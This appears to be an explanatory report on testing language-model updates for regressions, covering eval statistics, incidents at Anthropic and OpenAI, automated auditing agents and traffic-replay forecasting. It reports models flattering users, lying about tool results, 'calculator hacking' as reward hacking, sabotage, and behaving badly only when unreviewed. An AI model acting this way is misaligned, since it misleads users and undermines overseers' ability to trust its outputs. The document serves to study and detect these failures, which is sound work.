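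Repeating each item makes it much easier to detect small differences between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise in a model's answers to the same question from noise in the choice of questions. Repetition reduces only the noise in the answers, which is usually the larger part when a team compares two models item by item. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is significant. Pairing the results by item cuts this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers cuts it to between 2 and 4.

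In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each to find the questions on which the success rate had changed by more than noise would explain. A single run of each model at temperature zero missed 42% of these questions, and a quarter of the changes it did show were no larger than noise.

The repeated runs also showed a pattern like the Portuguese example, but milder. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall. It did reliably better on about 11% of questions and reliably worse on 10%, improving in economics, law and psychology but getting worse in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 and got worse in law. Cacioli found that randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many losses as Qwen showed, so the evidence of real damage is stronger for Llama.

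However, repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. A team learns less about a model's general mathematical ability from ten answers to each of 200 questions than from one answer to each of 2,000. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for "clustered" standard errors, which account for this. They can be more than three times as large as the uncorrected ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for calculating them.

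*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If a team's procedure often reports a regression in this test, the procedure is too sensitive to noise.

### Many tests and one threshold

Splitting a suite into categories exposes the Portuguese failure, but it also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose a team tests 20 categories separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It will get at least one alarm from an undamaged candidate

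$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

of the time. The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by 20 and react only to results that chance would produce 0.25% of the time. The Portuguese result still qualifies easily. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least 40 losses among 44 flips would be less than one in 100 million.

Smaller failures may not meet the stricter standard. If the 180 flips were spread evenly over 20 categories of 100 items, each category would have nine, and only a category where all nine were losses would meet the standard. A category with eight losses and one gain, a drop of 7 points, would be treated as noise.

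Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine many tests into one decision. The table shows them applied to the Portuguese example, assuming 20 equal categories with the remaining flips spread evenly over the other 19.

| Method | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | Treats all items as one large test | No alarm, since gains outnumber losses |
| Max drop test | Takes the category with the strongest sign of loss and asks how often chance would produce one as strong in any category | Alarm |
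| Fisher's method | Adds up the evidence of loss from every category | No alarm, since the other 19 dilute it |

The pooled test is best at finding a slight loss spread across the whole suite, which the max drop test might miss. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests does, which can at most triple the rate of false alarms.

A fixed threshold, such as "block any loss above 2 points", is easier to explain but less reliable. Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that store numbers less precisely to save memory and time. One version changed the score on 8.7% of items with no average loss. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. The 2-point rule would pass both, and a rule blocking any version that changes more than 5% of items would stop both. McNemar's test distinguishes the two versions because it compares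 the number of losses with the number of gains.

But statistical significance isn't enough to decide a release. With 20,000 items, the same method detected a 0.3-point loss in a larger model, and a developer might accept a loss that small for a cheaper service. A small suite, meanwhile, can miss serious damage. If 9% of items flip, a 2,000-item suite has about a 44% chance of detecting a true average loss of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 5,600 items. So a team has to decide how large a loss it will accept, perhaps separately for each category, and then check that the suite is large enough to detect it.

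Blocking a release after any failed test can cause too many false alarms. If an undamaged model passes each of 300 tasks 99% of the time, it will pass all 300 in only 5% of runs, and engineers will soon learn to ignore the failures. Comparing each candidate only with its immediate predecessor can miss a gradual decline. Ten updates that each lose 0.4 points will all pass a 1-point limit, though together they lose 4 points. An occasional comparison with a much older version would reveal the loss.

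### Items that cannot show a loss

A difficult benchmark may be excellent for measuring progress and still make a poor regression suite, because an item that the baseline always gets wrong can't reveal any damage. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama 3 failed 906 of the 2,000 questions on all ten attempts, so nearly half of the set was useless for detecting lost abilities.

Tests that the baseline always passes are better, but they can be too easy. A model that could reliably add ten-digit numbers might start failing at six digits and still get every two-digit sum right. Researchers call a test saturated when models pass essentially all of it. Anthropic notes that a saturated test can still track regressions, though it no longer shows improvement. However, it detects only regressions severe enough to make the model fail easy tasks. A good suite therefore also needs tasks near the limit of the baseline's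 ability, each run enough times to average out the noise.

To save money, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose scores are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with slight randomness and removed the questions whose score never changed. This cut the test almost in half and kept 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression and 89% of those caused by another. The method makes sense when a team is testing many similar compressed models. It seems riskier for an update with unknown side effects, because it removes the questions the model got right all ten times, and a wrong answer to one of those after the update is unusually good evidence of real damage.

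Adding a test to the suite once the model passes it creates a different problem. A task that the model completes 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing three trials in a row. If a team adds the task after three passes, it will fail about one run in five, and someone will investigate a regression that never happened. Running more trials before adding a test would prevent most of these false alarms.

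A frozen suite still needs maintenance. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28. Some instructions were too specific and some checks were too loose. Tasks can also break when outside software they rely on changes. Repairing the tasks raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. After a repair, a team has to rerun the baseline, or it may credit the candidate with an improvement that came from the repaired test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also removed saturated tasks, which makes sense for a public ranking, but a developer might want to keep them as regression tests.

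### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse for some users. Anthropic's testing missed each one for a different reason.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

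Here the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. A regression suite can measure how much intelligence a model loses in an update, but not whether users would rather wait for a better answer.

Anthropic meant the March 26 change to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The repeated clearing also made requests miss a cache that makes them cheaper, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

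This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger it. Anthropic's guide to evals recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, which reduces noise but makes it easy to miss faults that depend on a long history. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed it on April 10.

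Anthropic added the instruction about length on April 16, when it released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it had chosen. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

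The original evaluations were too narrow. Even in the broader set, Anthropic reports the drop on only one evaluation, and an average over all of them might well have hidden it. Anthropic doesn't give that evaluation's size or a margin of error, and one 3% drop among many tests could be chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though the questions were the same for both.

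The three changes also made one another harder to identify because they affected different users at different times. Together, the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems.

Anthropic now runs a broad suite, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. Any change that might trade intelligence for something else will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the exact public version, so they are more likely to encounter a fault like the one in idle sessions. A regression suite could catch that fault only if someone wrote a test that resumes an idle session and continues it for several turns.

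## Why a fixed list of tests misses failures nobody foresaw

A test that resumes an idle session is easy to write once someone knows that idle sessions cause trouble. It is harder to test for a failure that nobody foresaw. A suite of known probes can still catch such a failure by luck, but only if several things go right.

### Three conditions for catching a failure

A suite is a set of pairs, each made up of an input $x_i$ and a scoring rule $s_i$. The developer runs the candidate model $M$ on every input, applies the rules, and combines the marks into a case for or against release. In the simplest version, each mark has a weight $w_i$, and the developer releases the candidate if

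$$\sum_i w_i\,s_i\big(x_i,M(x_i)\big)$$

is high enough. In practice people usually weigh the results by judgement, but the same conditions apply. Some input has to provoke the failure, the rule for that input has to score the attribute that changed, and the result has to carry enough weight to affect the decision.

A failure can get through at any of these points. No test triggered the Claude Code bug in idle sessions. A model loses no marks for mentioning a goblin in a physics explanation if the grading rule checks only the answer. Anthropic's tests did show the drawback of lower reasoning effort, but the company accepted it.

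A fixed test suite stops a new failure only if one of its inputs triggers the failure, a rule scores it, and the developer acts on the result. If each condition had an even chance of being met, independently of the others, the suite would stop the failure one time in eight. Adding inputs doesn't help if no rule scores the behaviour, nor does improving the rule if the developer ignores the result.

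A suite can catch a problem whose cause nobody predicted. Anthropic's broader evaluations eventually exposed the effect of its length limit because people already thought code quality was worth testing. This section is about failures in kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to test, whatever their cause.

### Why a larger suite helps less than its size suggests

Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 of the situations in which people use a model. If a team draws 2,000 situations independently and at random, the chance that at least one provokes the failure is

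$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 86\%.$$

Now suppose the team's 2,000 items are 40 variations on each of 50 situations, and the failure depends on the situation rather than the wording. The chance of catching it falls to $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%. Adding another 2,000 variations on the same situations would leave the chance at 4.9%, while adding one item from each of ten new situations would raise it to 5.8%.

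Real suites tend to become clustered because teams add tests for what went wrong after an incident, as Anthropic does for Claude Code. These tests are useful, since a later update may well bring the same fault back. But teams write them after users have already met the failure, and they mostly cover similar cases. A team could add 500 items after complaints about invented citations and be no more likely to notice goblins appearing in the model's answers.

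Incidents are also a biased sample of failures. Users complain when a model crashes or insults them, but they are less likely to notice or complain when it agrees with them too readily.

People also change how they use a model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. A suite built from the previous year's bug reports would have contained few such requests.

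### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the time of this incident, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it typically tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model and evaluated the result. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which pushed the model toward whatever users tended to approve of.

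Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The feedback reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten optional changes can produce 1,024 different models. The developer therefore depends heavily on its tests of the final model.

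The offline evaluations, including those for behaviour, mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI made many versions, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

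OpenAI has expert testers chat with each candidate model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. The company says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In either account, OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and its users' approval, and it decided to launch the model.

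The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that the model gave unearned praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI also described more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

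OpenAI's account is detailed enough to show roughly where each check failed:

| Check | Did its inputs provoke flattery? | Did it score flattery as a fault? | Did its result count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Probably too seldom | No test tracked it specifically | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Probably seldom, since most concerned malicious users | No | Yes, they could block a release |
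| A/B tests | Yes, the inputs came from real users | No, approval counted in the model's favour | Yes |
| Expert testers | Yes | Partly, as a sense that something was off | Not enough |

The entry for the offline evaluations is the least certain, because OpenAI says only that they were not broad or deep enough. Their inputs may not have produced flattery, or they may have produced flattery that the graders ignored.

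The A/B tests failed even though they had the right inputs. One of their measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just added to the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well on that measure, and testing with more users would only have made the misleading result more precise. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

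After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality, among others, could block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to give expert testers more influence, to let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" test, and to publish the known limitations of each update.

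The new sycophancy tests mainly protect against a repeat of the same failure. Letting a tester's unease stop a launch could do more to prevent an unfamiliar one, because the tester doesn't have to name it in advance. But this will sometimes delay a good model because of a vague impression.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a late-March model called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A comparison between HH and GG would have measured only how much flattery HH added. To catch a fault that the baseline already has, a suite needs a fixed standard as well as a comparison.

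### New to the suite, but not to the field

Sycophancy was a known danger by April 2025. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI also had people researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy".

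The failure was already known in the field, but OpenAI's release suite didn't test for it. The incident is good evidence that developers leave even known failures out of their tests, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has imagined. A better example of an unimagined failure is calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, an odd behavior in which the model used a web tool to do sums.

A developer can fill the first kind of gap by reading other people's research or borrowing their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in early summer 2025, when each company ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the subjects tested. Two teams are unlikely to overlook exactly the same failures, though they have read much of the same literature.

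### Generating tests from a description

A developer can start with general principles and have language models come up with situations in which a candidate model might violate them, without waiting for an incident or writing every test by hand.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, tested models against 12 principles, such as that the assistant should not be racist or encourage illegal behaviour. Their method searches for categories of request, such as requests in Chinese about family roles, instead of single prompts. A model writes realistic requests within a category, the model under test answers them, and another model scores how badly each answer violates the principle. The search then moves toward the categories with the worst violations. A filter helps it avoid requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, since those would reveal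 little about ordinary use.

Across seven models, both search algorithms found categories with worse outputs than random sampling found with the same number of requests. Some of the results would have been hard to guess. Requests to predict future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity when they were written in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Nobody could write tests by hand for every such combination, since 20 languages, 100 topics and 10 formats already make 20,000.

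If OpenAI had run a search like this on every principle in its Model Spec, it would have had a test for sycophancy but probably not one for goblins, because few people would think to write a principle about them. The search also depends on the scoring model and on the public collections of past conversations from which the request-writing models learned what users ask.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct method for developers who already have a behaviour in mind. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a series of models interprets the description, invents scenarios, plays them out with the model under test and scores the conversations. The team produced test suites for four behaviours, including a severe form of sycophancy, in a few days. To check the method, they used system prompts to induce ten different quirks in models. Bloom distinguished nine of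 the altered models from the originals. The exception was the model prompted to promote itself, because the original already did so about as much.

Bloom greatly reduces the work of testing a behaviour, but someone has to name the behaviour first. Its results also depend on which models it uses. In one comparison, a quirk of increasing pep barely showed when GPT-5 played the user, with a gap of about 1 point on a ten-point scale, while other models produced gaps of about 6. For political questions, changing the model that invented the scenarios changed how partisan the scenarios were. A team that uses generated tests on successive updates therefore has to keep the generating models and settings the same.

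### Letting an agent look around

An auditing agent can adapt its tests as it runs them. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short "seed instruction", such as telling the agent to play a patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them. The agent then holds a conversation with the model under test, inventing documents and tool results as needed. If one approach fails, it can go back and try another. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales, including deception, self-preservation and a general one for anything that needs attention.

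The first release of Petri had 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more. Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely for new seeds and drawing on real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The general scale for anything worrying improves on a fixed scoring rule because the judge can flag behaviour that nobody listed. But the agent still starts from the seeds, and in 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may now be better at this.

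*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measure of how much such agents find. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. An investigating agent examined each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The rate rose to 58.0% when a second model generated many varied prompts for the agent, using a technique that drops the chat format.

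Adding summaries of Petri conversations lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but it changed what the agent found. The agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it, but identified a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the standard seeds concentrate on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. So a starting list can lead an agent to miss things it would otherwise have noticed.

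These success rates may be too high for a real update, because the agent knew that each model had something to find. They may also be too low, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards. Varied prompts helped a lot mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains were modest on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confessing.

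Looking for one serious and obvious fault is easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. That is encouraging, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

The material an auditing agent is given can matter as much as its skill. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material before it tested coding agents. In one pairing of auditor and model, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor could read the model's past attempts at a related benchmark. Across the pairings, most of the effect appeared even when the auditor saw only the benchmark's abstract, a paragraph describing the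 idea. Giving the auditor a real codebase, which other researchers had used to make tests more realistic, cut the score in another pairing from 4.8 to 1.3.

Each of these averages comes from about 20 conversations, and Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect for sycophancy or for obeying harmful instructions. The boost also disappeared when they framed the reward-hacking test differently. Still, a model that shows no problems in one audit may look quite different in another with a slightly different briefing, so audits that compare a baseline with a candidate have to use identical briefings.

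Large-scale search can find failures that few people would have put on a list. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. A tired user who asked one model for the best grout cleaner got a sensible recommendation followed by a sexual proposition. Another model answered an English question about a lifeboat in Russian. Some patterns appeared in 1% of responses to the relevant prompts, and others appeared almost every time.

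This is strong evidence that automatic search goes well beyond what people think of unaided. But the researchers chose the broad categories of bad behaviour to look for, such as harmful advice and false claims about the model's own actions. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each behaviour and looked only at responses to single messages. Under an early guide, advice to put ice on the skin was scored as encouraging self-harm. The number of patterns found is little evidence of how many remain or how often real users would run into them.

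### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

Most of these methods look for an input that provokes the failure. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to find failures without one. They trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard ways of coaxing out hidden behaviour produced the misbehaviour about equally often in these models and in five harmless controls, so an auditor who didn't think of the trigger could not use them to tell the two groups apart.

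Kane and colleagues then trained each model briefly on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only a small part of its weights to change. Models that already had the hidden tendency learned the behaviour faster. The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pretend to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable weights brought pretending to run code to 64% of the level that full training produced, and the other two behaviours to 0%.

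A developer checking an update can use the baseline as a control, giving it and the candidate the same brief training to see which learns faster. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often this method raises false alarms or misses real problems, so it isn't yet a dependable release test. It also requires a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, so the developer still has to guess how a model will misbehave, though no longer when. Agents that compare two models' responses can start with less, because they can investigate any differences they find.

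## Replaying real traffic through the old and new model

Paired traffic diffing compares two models' responses to inputs taken from conversations that people have already had with the baseline model. These conversations contain plenty of requests that testers would not have thought of if they had written the inputs themselves.

### The procedure

A team picks user messages at random from recent conversations and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The candidate and baseline models each write the next reply, under conditions as close to the live service as the team can manage, and the team compares the two replies.

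For the citation update, one prefix might come from a student's conversation about medieval trade. The student asked for an outline, got one, and then wrote "where did you read that?" The citation eval may contain nothing like this, because its prompts look like requests for sources.

Every eligible message should have the same chance of selection, so that the replay can estimate how often the candidate will misbehave in ordinary use. If 12 of 100,000 replayed replies cite a court case that doesn't exist, that would suggest a rate of about 12 per 100,000 after release. Many test sets are collected from conversations in which an older model misbehaved. These are useful for checking whether a known fault has gone, but they give little idea of how common faults will be after release.

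Williams and colleagues write $r_c(X\to Y)$ for the rate at which model $X$ shows misbehaviour $c$ when it answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$. They use this rate to forecast $r_c(X)$, the rate after $X$ is released. They then run the same graders on $X$'s real conversations to measure the forecast's error.

### Why the baseline has to answer again

Generating new baseline replies is useful even though the team already has the originals, because the originals came from the live service and the candidate's replies come from a test pipeline that never reproduces the service exactly. If the pipeline's search tool returns fewer results, for example, both models may invent more citations there than they would for a user. Comparing the candidate's replies with the originals would then wrongly attribute the extra citations to the model change.

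Suppose the baseline's original replies contain 200 invented citations per 100,000, and the candidate produces 240 in the pipeline. The candidate looks 20% worse. The team then runs the baseline through the same pipeline and gets 300, so on equal terms the candidate is 20% better. If the pipeline inflates both rates by the same factor, the team should expect about

$$200\times\frac{240}{300}=160$$

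per 100,000 after release.

In Williams and colleagues' figures for harassing replies, GPT-5.2 had a live rate of 56.0 per 100,000 but a replay rate of only 37.6. The newer GPT-5.4 had a replay rate of 36.5. Comparing that with GPT-5.2's live rate would have suggested a 35% fall, while comparing the two replays suggested a 3% fall. The live rate rose by 13% after release, to 63.4, so rerunning the baseline removed most of the error but still predicted the wrong direction.

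The correction works less well when a fault in the pipeline affects one model more than the other, perhaps because only the candidate tends to use a certain tool, but it is still better than no correction. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI bases its forecasts on comparing a replay by the new model with one by GPT-5.5.

### How a replay differs from an A/B test

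In a replay, the candidate and the baseline answer the same message, so a person can compare the two replies directly. Nobody outside the company receives the candidate's reply, so a dangerous answer does no harm. In an A/B test, some users talk to the candidate while others talk to the baseline. The two groups write different messages, so a team can compare only the groups' averages.

However, only a live test can show what users do next, such as asking the same question again, giving up, or coming back the next day. These signals can mislead, as they did when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Replaying ordinary conversations would probably have produced many pairs in which the new model flattered the user more than the old one did, but a person or a grader would still have had to notice the flattery and count it as a fault.

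Live and offline tests can also disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT's models, describes simulated conversations about self-harm in which the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its live experiments and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated users were adversarial, so ordinary users may rarely trigger the problem. The live experiments may also have been too small to detect a rare harm. A replay could help decide between these explanations, but it would need several hundred thousand conversations because such replies are rare. In earlier models, Williams and colleagues found unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of only about 5 per 100,000.

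### Whose conversations the team can use

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so replaying their conversations raises privacy problems. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. An automatic process first removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons.

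They left out Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, from other companies' software and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also left out any conversation with an attached file.

The forecasts therefore cover only part of what people do with the models. If an update made a model misread uploaded spreadsheets, this replay would contain no examples of the failure. People who refuse to share their data may also ask about different subjects from those who agree, and a replay can't show how the candidate responds to them.

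### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four versions of the "Thinking" model in ChatGPT. They took about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, covering August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background.

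The forecasts for the two middle releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts in public on March 6, before the release. It then improved the pipeline and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. So the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, though the team didn't make them entirely before release. Five of the 20 show how much their quality varied (rates are per 100,000 replies):

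| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools, which covers misreported or invented results from tools such as web search, tripled, and the replay predicted almost exactly that increase. This forecast would have been a valuable warning. The replay also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

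OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across the three releases that the team forecast, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, a forecast that no rate would change would probably correlate well too, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others.

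The team also checked whether replay could predict the direction of a change. They compared it with OpenAI's existing sets of hard prompts for nine kinds of harmful content, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, the live rate for one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

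Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model got a perfect score on those prompts, so they predicted no change, which is a real weakness. Without the extremism cases, replay got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7 of 10. Replay still looks better, but its lead is narrower and the sample is small. When the team included all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay got 84% of the large changes right.

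Replay did not beat the forecast that nothing would change. To compare forecasts, the team scored each one by how surprising it made the live results:

$$-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N},$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of cases in $N$ live replies. Lower scores are better. If $p$ is close to zero, $\ln p$ is a large negative number, so the score heavily penalises a forecast that a misbehaviour will almost vanish when it doesn't.

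For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than the no-change forecast on 11 of 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the study gives no evidence that replay's forecasts were better overall. A few large errors strongly affected the average, and replay would have scored better on average if fabricated facts had been excluded.

The no-change forecast did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Where the live rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, replay was closer than the no-change forecast for only three of nine misbehaviours, because the pipeline's own errors were larger than the changes. Where the rate changed more, replay was closer for eight of eleven. A team can't choose to trust replay only in those cases, because it doesn't know which rates will change. But the no-change forecast can never give a warning, and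 getting one is the main reason to test an update.

Replay estimated rates better than the hard prompts did for six of the nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had already seen the live results when they found and fixed an error that made the hard prompts look worse than they were, so they say the corrected result shouldn't count as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

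GPT-5.1 learned a new behavior that nobody had been testing for. To do a sum, it sometimes typed the sum into its web-browsing tool and acted as if it had searched for something, when it hadn't looked anything up. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and classed it as reward hacking.

Williams and colleagues later took conversations from the GPT-5 period, substituted GPT-5.1's replies, and ran an automated audit for misbehaviour missing from the existing list. They found calculator hacking. If OpenAI had run this audit before releasing GPT-5.1, it would have known about the behaviour in advance. The method works even if the original conversations contain no examples, because users had already asked the questions that led GPT-5.1 to behave this way.

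This is the best evidence that a replay can find an unforeseen failure before users do, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common. Although the audit was automated, the researchers already knew about the behaviour. They found no new kind of misbehaviour when they audited GPT-5.4's live conversations, so that release was not a test of whether the method can find one.

The same habit produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A team relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had nearly disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had tripled.

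### Faults in the pipeline and changes in traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the test pipeline differs from the live service, or because users send different messages after the release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4)}=\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}\times\frac{r_c(5.4\to5.2)}{r_c(5.4\to5.4)}.$$

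In the first ratio on the right, the model and the users are the same, so a gap must come from the pipeline or from chance. In the second, the model and the pipeline are the same and only the source of the prefixes differs. The two errors can cancel. For example, the forecast will be right by luck if the pipeline halves a rate and the older prefixes double it.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the pipeline. With a perfect pipeline, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

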